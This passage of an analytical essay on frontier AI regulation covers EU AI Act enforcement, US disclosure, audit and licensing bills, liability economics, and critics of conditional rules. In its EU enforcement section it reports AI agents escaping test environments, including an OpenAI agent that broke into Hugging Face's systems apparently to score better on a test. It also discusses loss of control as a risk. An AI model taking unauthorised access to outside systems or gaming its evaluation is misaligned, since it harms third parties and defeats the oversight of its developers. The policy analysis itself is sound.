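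A large developer could pay a fine on this scale, though it would be unpleasant. It is hard to predict whether a developer would rather pay than withdraw a successful model. That would presumably depend on whether the Commission could keep fining it if it kept refusing. The procedure also takes time. Under rules in force since 10 August 2026, summarised on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, a company may see the Commission's file and respond in writing to preliminary findings before any fine.

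Political pressure may slow enforcement further. Soares recalls that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within four weeks of getting its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Office required some developers of the most advanced models to answer questions about safety, security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It also sent questions about training data summaries and copyright to more than 30 other companies that had not published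 such summaries and had stayed out of the informal dialogues.

The Commission did not name the recipients of the requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, thought that supervision before August had been very cooperative and that the new requests were more probing than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

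On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly told AI companies to get their advanced models under control and reminded them that the Commission could have a model recalled in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about attacks by OpenAI's agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The Commission had not previously mentioned recall in connection with particular incidents.

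In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. In a speech in Dublin, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the office had sent requests but did not name the companies. One topic was whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

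The questions had become more specific by late November. Uuk describes a further request asking the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December it had announced no finding of infringement, no fine and no restriction on any model in the case. Four months is a short time for such an investigation. When the Commission began enforcing the Digital Services Act against large platforms in 2023, it opened formal proceedings within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The AI Office also has fewer staff for the work.

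### The Hugging Face break-in

The Act's most severe challenge so far came in July 2026, a few weeks before the Commission's powers began. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. An agent got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's working systems, apparently to do better on the test. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

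Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems. This happened because someone had misconfigured test environments that should have had no internet connection. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

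An AI system attacking an outside company without anyone's instruction is very close to what legislators meant by loss of control, but many lawyers doubt that the Act applies. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page, excludes models used "for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A separate provision more broadly excludes research, testing and development before market entry. If an unreleased model is not a general-purpose model under the Act, its developer has no Article 55 duties towards it, even if the model is dangerous.

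The Commission reads the law differently. An official quoted by Punto Informatico accepted that the rules do not apply during a test, but argued that they start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The text of the Act offers some support for this reading. The exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and an agent attacking a real company's servers is no longer in a laboratory. The duty to notify the Commission during training also suggests that legislators did not mean to leave a model entirely unregulated until its release.

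These arguments have weaknesses. In the Act, real-world testing means a planned trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test inside. Placing a model on the market means supplying it to others as part of a business, which hardly describes an escape. The duty to notify may exist only so that the AI Office can prepare for models that companies intend to sell. The lawyers' reading fits the Act's wording better, but the Commission's fits its purpose better, since the Act names loss of control as a risk. Only the EU's courts can settle the question, and they will get the chance only if the Commission makes a decision that a company challenges.

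The exclusion in the definition covers a model only before it goes on the market. The Next Web reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved in the break-in was Sol, then the company's flagship, although other accounts treat the models as unreleased. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI owed Article 55 duties for it, and testing it would not clearly have been exempt from them.

Even if the Commission is right, its reading of the Act would not have prevented the attack, because on the official's account the Act begins to apply after a model has escaped, when the harm may already have happened. The AI Office could not have inspected OpenAI's test environment for a wholly unreleased model in June and ordered the company to fix it. It can, however, ask how a company contains its models if that company already sells other models in Europe, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Its requests seem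 to rely on this power, and a developer that wants good relations with its regulator may well improve its testing before a court decides whether it must.

### When the Act can stop a model

The Act gives the Commission no power to stop a training run, even if it learns of a large one early through the duty to notify. The run may also take place in Texas or Arizona, where the Commission could not send inspectors. A company that signed the Code has promised to stop development if it finds the risk unacceptable. The AI Office can question the company's judgement, though its case for doing so would be stronger once the model was on the market.

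The Act also mostly doesn't cover internal deployment. Under its recitals, a model does not count as placed on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to write code for the next one could plausibly rely on this exemption. A developer could therefore use the most capable model in the world to speed up AI research for months without the model becoming subject to Article 55. Recursive self-improvement would mostly happen through this kind of exempt internal use.

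The Commission clearly has power over a model once it is released in the EU. It can then demand an evaluation, require safeguards, and ask the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. But the Act sets no waiting period, so a model will normally be in use before an evaluation is finished. The Commission could act on the first day only if it had already gathered evidence, probably from a cooperating provider.

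Even a successful withdrawal would apply only to the EU. The developer could still sell the model in America and Asia and use it in its own research, though the lost European revenue might slow its next training run somewhat. A company that expected trouble with regulators might launch later in Europe. Withdrawing an open-weight model would achieve even less, because people could keep using the copies they had downloaded.

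The bans on particular uses are firmer than this, because they require no finding about a model's overall risk. If an authority discovers a service making intimate deepfakes, it only has to establish what the service does. These bans stop the service but leave the underlying general-purpose model available for everything else.

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. A company that sells a commercial model keeps its ordinary duties under the Act if an army also buys the model, but it would have none for a version built solely for a defence ministry. Governments that worry about losing control of advanced AI have therefore exempted the systems they are most likely to connect to weapons.

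## Disclosure, audit, licensing and liability: the other regulatory approaches

The EU AI Act leaves developers to assess their own models and lets a regulator intervene once a model is on sale. American lawmakers began with a lighter requirement to publish information, and have since argued about whether to add outside audits or a power to block models. Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause and doesn't require a regulator.

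### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. Its heavier duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, which the EU Act mostly does not cover.

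No official has to approve any of this. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. At the revenue figure used earlier, OpenAI takes in that much in about seven and a half minutes, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can also count, under stricter conditions. A company might therefore not have to report that its agent broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

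New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with SB 53's wording. According to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*, her rewrite removed the higher penalties and key measures on potentially harmful models. The final law takes effect in January 2027 and differs a little from California's. It gives companies 72 hours to report incidents, creates a state office to supervise the companies, and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

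The ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models is gone. The original bill didn't require anyone to approve a model in advance, but it would have let the attorney general argue in court that a company should have held a model back, even if the company had followed its own safety plan exactly.

Many supporters of these laws saw disclosure as a first step. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Published tests and incident reports would provide evidence for more precise laws later. By June 2026 he thought there was enough evidence and that it was time for binding rules. The clearest evidence, in his view, was that Anthropic's Mythos model could find weaknesses in software.

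### Audits

Under a disclosure law, outsiders mostly have to take a company's word for what it does. Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic helped to pass in 2026, therefore adds independent audits. How much an audit achieves depends on what the auditor has to decide. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own plan will pass a weak plan as easily as a strong one. For the auditor to judge whether the plan is good enough, someone has to set a standard.

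The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, is more demanding. It would require the largest developers to retain an "independent verification organisation" to judge continuously whether their safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. According to a summary from the office of Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two lead sponsors, the Commerce Department would license these organisations, which could see unredacted records at any time. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

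Two California bills from 2025 dealt with audits. SB 813 offered developers a reason to seek an audit voluntarily. A private body approved by the state would certify a developer's safety practices, and certification would help the developer defend itself if someone later sued over injury or damage. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their conduct.

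SB 813 could backfire, because a company that expects a certificate to protect it in court has less reason to do more than the certificate requires. The public would then rely heavily on the judgement of a certifier that depends on developers for its income. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, which is one reason the United States created a public body to inspect them after the collapse of the energy company Enron.

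The risk of lenient audits is greatest where anyone can set up as an auditor. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft law from Anthropic under which evaluators would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Licensing auditors reduces this problem if the government is willing to withdraw licences from lenient ones. Even with a good auditor, an unfavourable report stops a model only if an official or judge has the power to act on it.

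### Licences to release and to train

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described how licensing, which makes developers wait for an authority's approval, might apply to frontier AI. Developers would first register and report on their work so that the regulator understood what it was regulating. A company would then need a licence to release a model widely, and would get one by showing that it met a set of safety standards.

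The paper also discussed licences for development, since a model can do harm before its release. To get one, a developer might have to protect its weights properly and assess the risks before starting a training run. Some other fields already have similar requirements. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and most people who work with certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, pass security checks and accept inspections.

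Anderljung and colleagues thought the licensing they proposed was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. They worried that requiring licences for the models of 2023 might be an excessive burden, and warned that regulation could hold back research on making AI safer. An agency without enough expertise would enforce a licence badly, because it could not tell whether an application was sound or just well written.

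In his June 2026 essay, Amodei argues, in effect, that it is time for something like this. He takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his model. An approved outside tester would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

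The proposal is looser than aviation law on prior approval. A new airliner may not carry passengers until the FAA has certified the design, but Amodei's essay doesn't say whether a company must wait for the government's answer before releasing a model. A power over releases is also poorly suited to one of the four dangers, automated AI research, because that research happens inside the company and doesn't require a release.

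The Boeing 737 MAX also shows a risk of relying on outside testing. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional inquiry criticised the arrangement. Independent testers would be better than a company's own employees, but the government would still need enough experts of its own to check their work.

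### Regulating companies instead of models

All these schemes have to define whom they cover, and most start from the compute used to train a model. The Carnegie Endowment's proposal to regulate companies instead grew out of dissatisfaction with that measure. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites SB 1047, a California bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Shortly after the governor vetoed it in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models largely by using more compute to answer each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training compute was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

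Even counting the compute used to train a model is difficult, because companies use one model to generate training data for another, and training runs fail and restart. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should count that computation, and whether it should cover a small model designed by a large one. These questions can be answered, but states might answer them differently, and companies would have an incentive to stay just below the threshold. A company could train fifty models at 9 × 10^25 FLOP each, using 4.5 × 10^27 in total, without any of them reaching a threshold of 10^26.

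A law could instead apply to models with dangerous abilities. But that would give companies a reason not to look for such abilities, which are also hardest to measure during training, when they first appear.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Such a company could report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its models, so nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a "new" one. A regulator could also consider the risks of combining a company's models. For example, a capable agent might lack the knowledge to make biological weapons, while a weaker model at the same company has it. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but the company could connect them.

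A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers any such trick would be obvious. They have more trouble with the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models, since small companies the law doesn't cover would then have systems that can do great harm. They admit they have no very good solution, and suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

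This approach settles whom a law covers but not how strict it is. The duties could range from publishing information to undergoing constant inspections, as nuclear plants do. SB 53 already takes this approach in part, because its revenue test applies to the company, though its compute threshold applies to the model.

### China's filing rules and the White House accord

China has required something close to a licence since August 2023. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. This is formally a filing, but in practice the internet regulator reviews and tests a service before it may launch. The regulator has published the names of hundreds of services that have completed the process.

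A technical standard from 2024 shows what officials look for. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of them political. Its model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of the harmless ones. These tests provide little evidence of whether a model could help to attack a power grid or escape its developer's control. The rules also exempt research and any service that the Chinese public cannot use, so a company may train a model as capable as it likes and use it internally without filing.

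The United States has instead opted for a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. A company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. Such a promise can quickly spread good practice among companies already inclined to follow it, and a public promise is awkward to abandon.

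### Congress and the states

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Much of the argument in Washington has been over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The technology industry wants a single national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says that conflicting requirements weigh most on small businesses and may lead some services to leave a state (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on its own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

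The complaint is weaker for frontier developers than it seems from these numbers. Most state AI bills have nothing to do with training large models, and New York based its frontier law on California's. The small businesses that Schruers worries about are also exempt from the heavier duties.

State lawmakers reply that they are acting because Congress has not, and that a federal freeze would last too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the same panel. His bill, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans, died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against a three-year freeze.

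The Trump administration first hoped Congress would preempt state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace some state AI laws by implication. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel state law. But pressure can work even without that authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court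 had ruled on the lawsuits against it.

The main bill in Congress began as a bipartisan draft in June, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Besides the audits, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. That power would cover unreleased models, which the European Commission's power does not clearly cover. In return, states could not impose new requirements on developers for audits, incident reports or transparency about risk.

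On 16 October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. It would also require testing and independent evaluation, but would make a dangerous model much harder to stop. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

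Hashim adds that the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators and would have to weigh the harm that an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models because of catastrophic risk, and would not let the Commerce Department set safety standards or standards for evaluators. Calvin concludes that the draft might make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law. thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, suspects that Anthropic fears government action against itself more than it fears a government unable to act against anyone.

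That fear has some basis, since the administration had forced the company to suspend its newest models in June. Bullock considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but still "pretty reasonable", and points out that emergency powers are the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. A court hearing is a sensible protection against favouritism, but a government that must first prove its case to a judge may well act too slowly in an emergency. A better compromise might let the department suspend a model at once and require a judge to review the order within days. The draft does improve on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on security, escapes and automated AI research.

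Anthropic's position on preemption was harder to defend because in June it had said states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would revise the draft. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough".

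The November elections changed the bargaining. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act, under which federal law would set a floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stronger ones in place. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Companies would still face different rules in different states, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as stronger.

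Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so Trahan will have to reintroduce hers in January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A strong law will therefore need either many Republican votes or the signature of a president who has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces".

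### Liability and what a company can lose

Ordinary American law already lets people sue an AI developer whose carelessness injures them. SB 1047 would have spelled out the duty to take reasonable care against critical harms and let California's attorney general seek damages. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained when liability works. A company usually knows more than a regulator about its own risks and the cost of reducing them. If it has to pay for whatever harm it does, it can work out which precautions are worthwhile without detailed rules from the state.

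Shavell also identified conditions under which liability fails. Victims may be unable to sue, for instance because nobody can trace a home-made virus to the chatbot that helped design it. Or the harm may exceed the value of everything the company owns, a case he analysed further in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Take a developer worth $1 trillion whose next model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

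0.01 × $20 trillion = $200 billion

but a court can take no more than the company has, so its own expected loss is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

Suppose an AI company bears 5 per cent of the risk of a disaster and other people bear the rest. A year of extra safety work would halve the chance of disaster, which is worth $100 billion to society but only $5 billion to the company. A company concerned only with its own losses would therefore refuse to spend $6 billion on that work.

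A negligence rule helps somewhat. If courts would hold a developer liable only when it had skipped the safety work, doing the work would remove its whole expected loss of $10 billion, so it would pay up to that amount for it. This is still only a tenth of what the work is worth. Even $10 billion is probably too high, because an AI company's value consists largely of profits that investors expect, and these would vanish in a disaster before any victim could collect them. After the worst disasters, there might also be no working court to sue in.

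A government could require developers to buy insurance before they train or release a model. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster will inspect the company and charge more for dangerous work, so the company pays for the risk in advance. But a policy covering the whole risk in the example would have to pay out $19 trillion, far more than the world's insurers could. Nuclear power has the same problem. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together provide about $16 billion for an accident. Congress would have to decide what to do about any damage beyond that. Compulsory insurance would therefore work well for accidents costing billions, but less well for the catastrophes that most worry supporters of a slowdown.

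The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way to deal with those in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. In the example, the part of the expected harm that the company escapes is

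0.01 × ($20 trillion − $1 trillion) = $190 billion

If the same carelessness has a probability q of producing such a near miss, the extra damages in each case should be

$190 billion ÷ q

At q = 50 per cent this is $380 billion, which the company could just about pay. At 10 per cent it is $1.9 trillion, which would again bankrupt the company. The method works only if near misses are common, which in this example means q is at least 19 per cent.

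Weil's proposal also faces legal obstacles. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might cause a few million dollars of damage, so a court could normally add at most tens of millions. The proposal would need new legislation or for courts to change their approach, and a jury would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened.

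### The approaches compared

| Approach | What triggers the duty | Who checks | Can anyone say no? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (SB 53, RAISE) | Training above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | State officials and the public | No | Mainly release, with some reporting on internal use |
| Audit with emergency power (FRONTIER Act, July version) | Training above 10^26 FLOP; audits only for the largest developers | Licensed auditors | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Development and release |
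| Anthropic's leaked draft | Developing a frontier model | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Release and use |
| Licence (Anderljung and colleagues) | Plan to release, or possibly train, a frontier model | Licensing authority | Yes, and the model waits until the authority agrees | Release, possibly training |
| Aviation model (Amodei, June 2026) | Compute threshold | Approved outside testers | The government | Release |
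| Company-based rules (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | For example, over $1 billion a year spent on AI research | Depends on the duties chosen | Depends on the duties chosen | All of the company's frontier work |
| Chinese filing rules | Public service able to influence opinion | Internet regulator | Yes, and the service waits | Before public launch |
| White House accord | The company's signature | Outside auditor and board committee | Nobody outside the company | Whatever the company agrees to |
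| Liability | Harm, usually | Courts | Rarely before harm occurs | Mostly after release |

Lawmakers can combine several of these approaches. A published safety plan gives an injured person a standard to cite in court, and an insurer could use audit reports to set premiums. A licensing authority could also require proof of insurance, so that a developer that no insurer would cover could not start training.

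## The argument that rules alone are not enough

Under almost every approach described so far, a developer may go ahead if it meets certain conditions, or may go ahead and pay for any harm later. Some critics think that no set of conditions would be enough for frontier AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. The worst harms could be irreversible, so someone has to prevent them. Punishment would come too late.
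2. To prevent them with conditional rules, someone has to state in advance what counts as safe and test whether each model meets that description.
3. Nobody can yet do this reliably enough.
4. Law changes more slowly than AI does, and the companies that know most about AI help to write it.

The argument's conclusion is that rules allowing AI development under certain conditions will also allow dangerous development. This conclusion depends mostly on the first three premises. The fourth is a reply to the hope that lawmakers will improve the rules in time.

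### Harm that cannot be undone

After a car crash, a court can make the manufacturer pay, and other manufacturers learn from it. Shavell's analysis of liability showed that this works badly when the harm exceeds everything the company owns. An engineered pandemic, or the escape of an AI system that nobody could switch off, might also leave no chance to apply the lesson.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known objection. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but remained tools under human control. They expect AI's large effects to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work before a new ability makes much difference. Electric power barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first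 power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around it. Slow adoption gives governments time to deal with particular harms as they appear. After the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, for instance, American regulators introduced curbs on automated trading.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. Most of the defences would lie outside the AI model. A model cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster when either asks for a persuasive email, but an email filter can catch the fraud whether a person or a model wrote it. Likewise, controls on dangerous biological materials work against terrorists whether or not they use chatbots. But restricting access to powerful models creates a single point of failure, since a leak or a cheaper training method could undo the restriction.

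They do not oppose regulation as such. They point out that most high-risk sectors already have strict rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI, and they support incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, adds that their argument does not count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions) a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that in early 2025 seemed to have a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But astronomers could study the asteroid without bringing it closer, whereas some of the evidence about whether very capable AI can escape control may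 come only from building it.

The Hugging Face break-in also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's account of where the danger arises, more than against their remedy. They argued that the risks come mainly from deployment, and that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gave it access to important ones. OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them, during a test inside the company. But the damage was limited, and Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend better security at the target.

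*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay written in reply, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI may not keep behaving like earlier technologies. But it accepts that the original's policy conclusions may be right, because of the risk that the West would slow its own defences while its adversaries improved their weapons.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the journalist Derek Thompson in a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Thompson accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far, but thinks its risks are not normal, because AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker does not have to wait for slow-moving organisations to adopt AI, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They still prefer resilience,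 partly because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so restrictions cause little delay unless governments make them increasingly severe.

They also think a restriction needs stronger justification the more it rests on harm that has not yet occurred, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later relented, and encryption now protects online banking. They acknowledge that their case has a weak point, because resilience needs many agencies to spend money and work together competently, and the federal government has a poor record at this.

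The claim that the worst harms could be irreversible still holds, since it is only a claim about what is possible. But Narayanan and Kapoor have found a gap in the argument. Even if a harm must be prevented, the developer may not have to be the one who prevents it. A company that makes DNA to order could refuse to supply a dangerous sequence, no matter how capable the customer's chatbot is. This works for attacks that depend on a step someone else controls. It works less well against an AI system that evades its developer's control, because nobody can list in advance everything that would need defending.

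### Stating what counts as safe

Lawmakers can try to avoid defining safety in advance by writing a standard instead of a rule. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow, in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), explained the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, a court settles much of the content afterwards. Rules take more work to write, while standards take more work each time someone has to follow or apply them. If a rule costs an extra F to write, and a standard costs an extra s in each of n cases, the rule is cheaper overall when

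n × s > F

Suppose a detailed testing rule for frontier models takes $50 million of expert work, and each decision under a standard costs an extra $1 million in legal advice and argument. The rule pays for itself after 50 models. But if companies release 20 such models a year and the rule is out of date after one year, it never recovers its cost. On cost alone, standards therefore seem better suited to frontier AI, because it has few developers and their products keep changing.

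A standard such as "take reasonable care" also covers dangers that nobody foresaw when it was written. A company can run four required tests and ignore an obvious fifth danger without breaking the rule, but it could hardly claim to have taken reasonable care. However, drivers know roughly what reasonable care means only because courts have decided many cases about crashes. For frontier AI, the first clear ruling might come after a disaster, and until then a careful company and a careless one could both sincerely claim to comply. The EU tries to solve this by combining the vague duties of Article 55 with a detailed Code of Practice, but someone still has to write those details in advance.

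Another approach is to make the developer prove that its model is safe. Britain did something similar for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Operators now have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an installation is safe enough. The people who know the installation best do this work, so the regulator does not have to think of every hazard or devise every test.

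Shifting the burden of proof changes who does the work and what happens when evidence is missing, and it means that nobody has to define safety in advance. But the regulator still has to be able to tell a good safety case from a bad one. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that it was full of errors and that the people responsible had generally assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

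### Complying on paper

The Nimrod safety case was an example of paper compliance, in which the documents existed but did little for safety. Precise rules are particularly open to this because a company can satisfy the wording and do nothing more.

thezvi brings a related charge against Anthropic. The company wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 while keeping its older Responsible Scaling Policy, and he concludes that it is willing to submit one document for the law and another "for real". Nobody disputes that there are two documents. Anthropic announced the arrangement itself in December 2025. It explained that the compliance framework would meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the scaling policy would remain its voluntary view of best practice, which might go beyond the law or differ from it.

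This is a fair answer to any suggestion of deceit. A company may openly promise more than the law requires, and having two documents does not show that its staff ignore either. The more serious problem is that SB 53 makes only the compliance framework binding. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company can openly withdraw a voluntary promise whenever it likes. Even a well-meaning company's lawyers will advise it to put as little as possible into the document the state can enforce. Companies that write their own rules under such a law will therefore tend to include the promises they are surest of keeping.

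### Testing what nobody fully understands

A developer that sincerely wanted to prove its model safe would run into a statistical limit. If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, the most one can say with 95 per cent confidence is that its failure rate is below about

3 ÷ n

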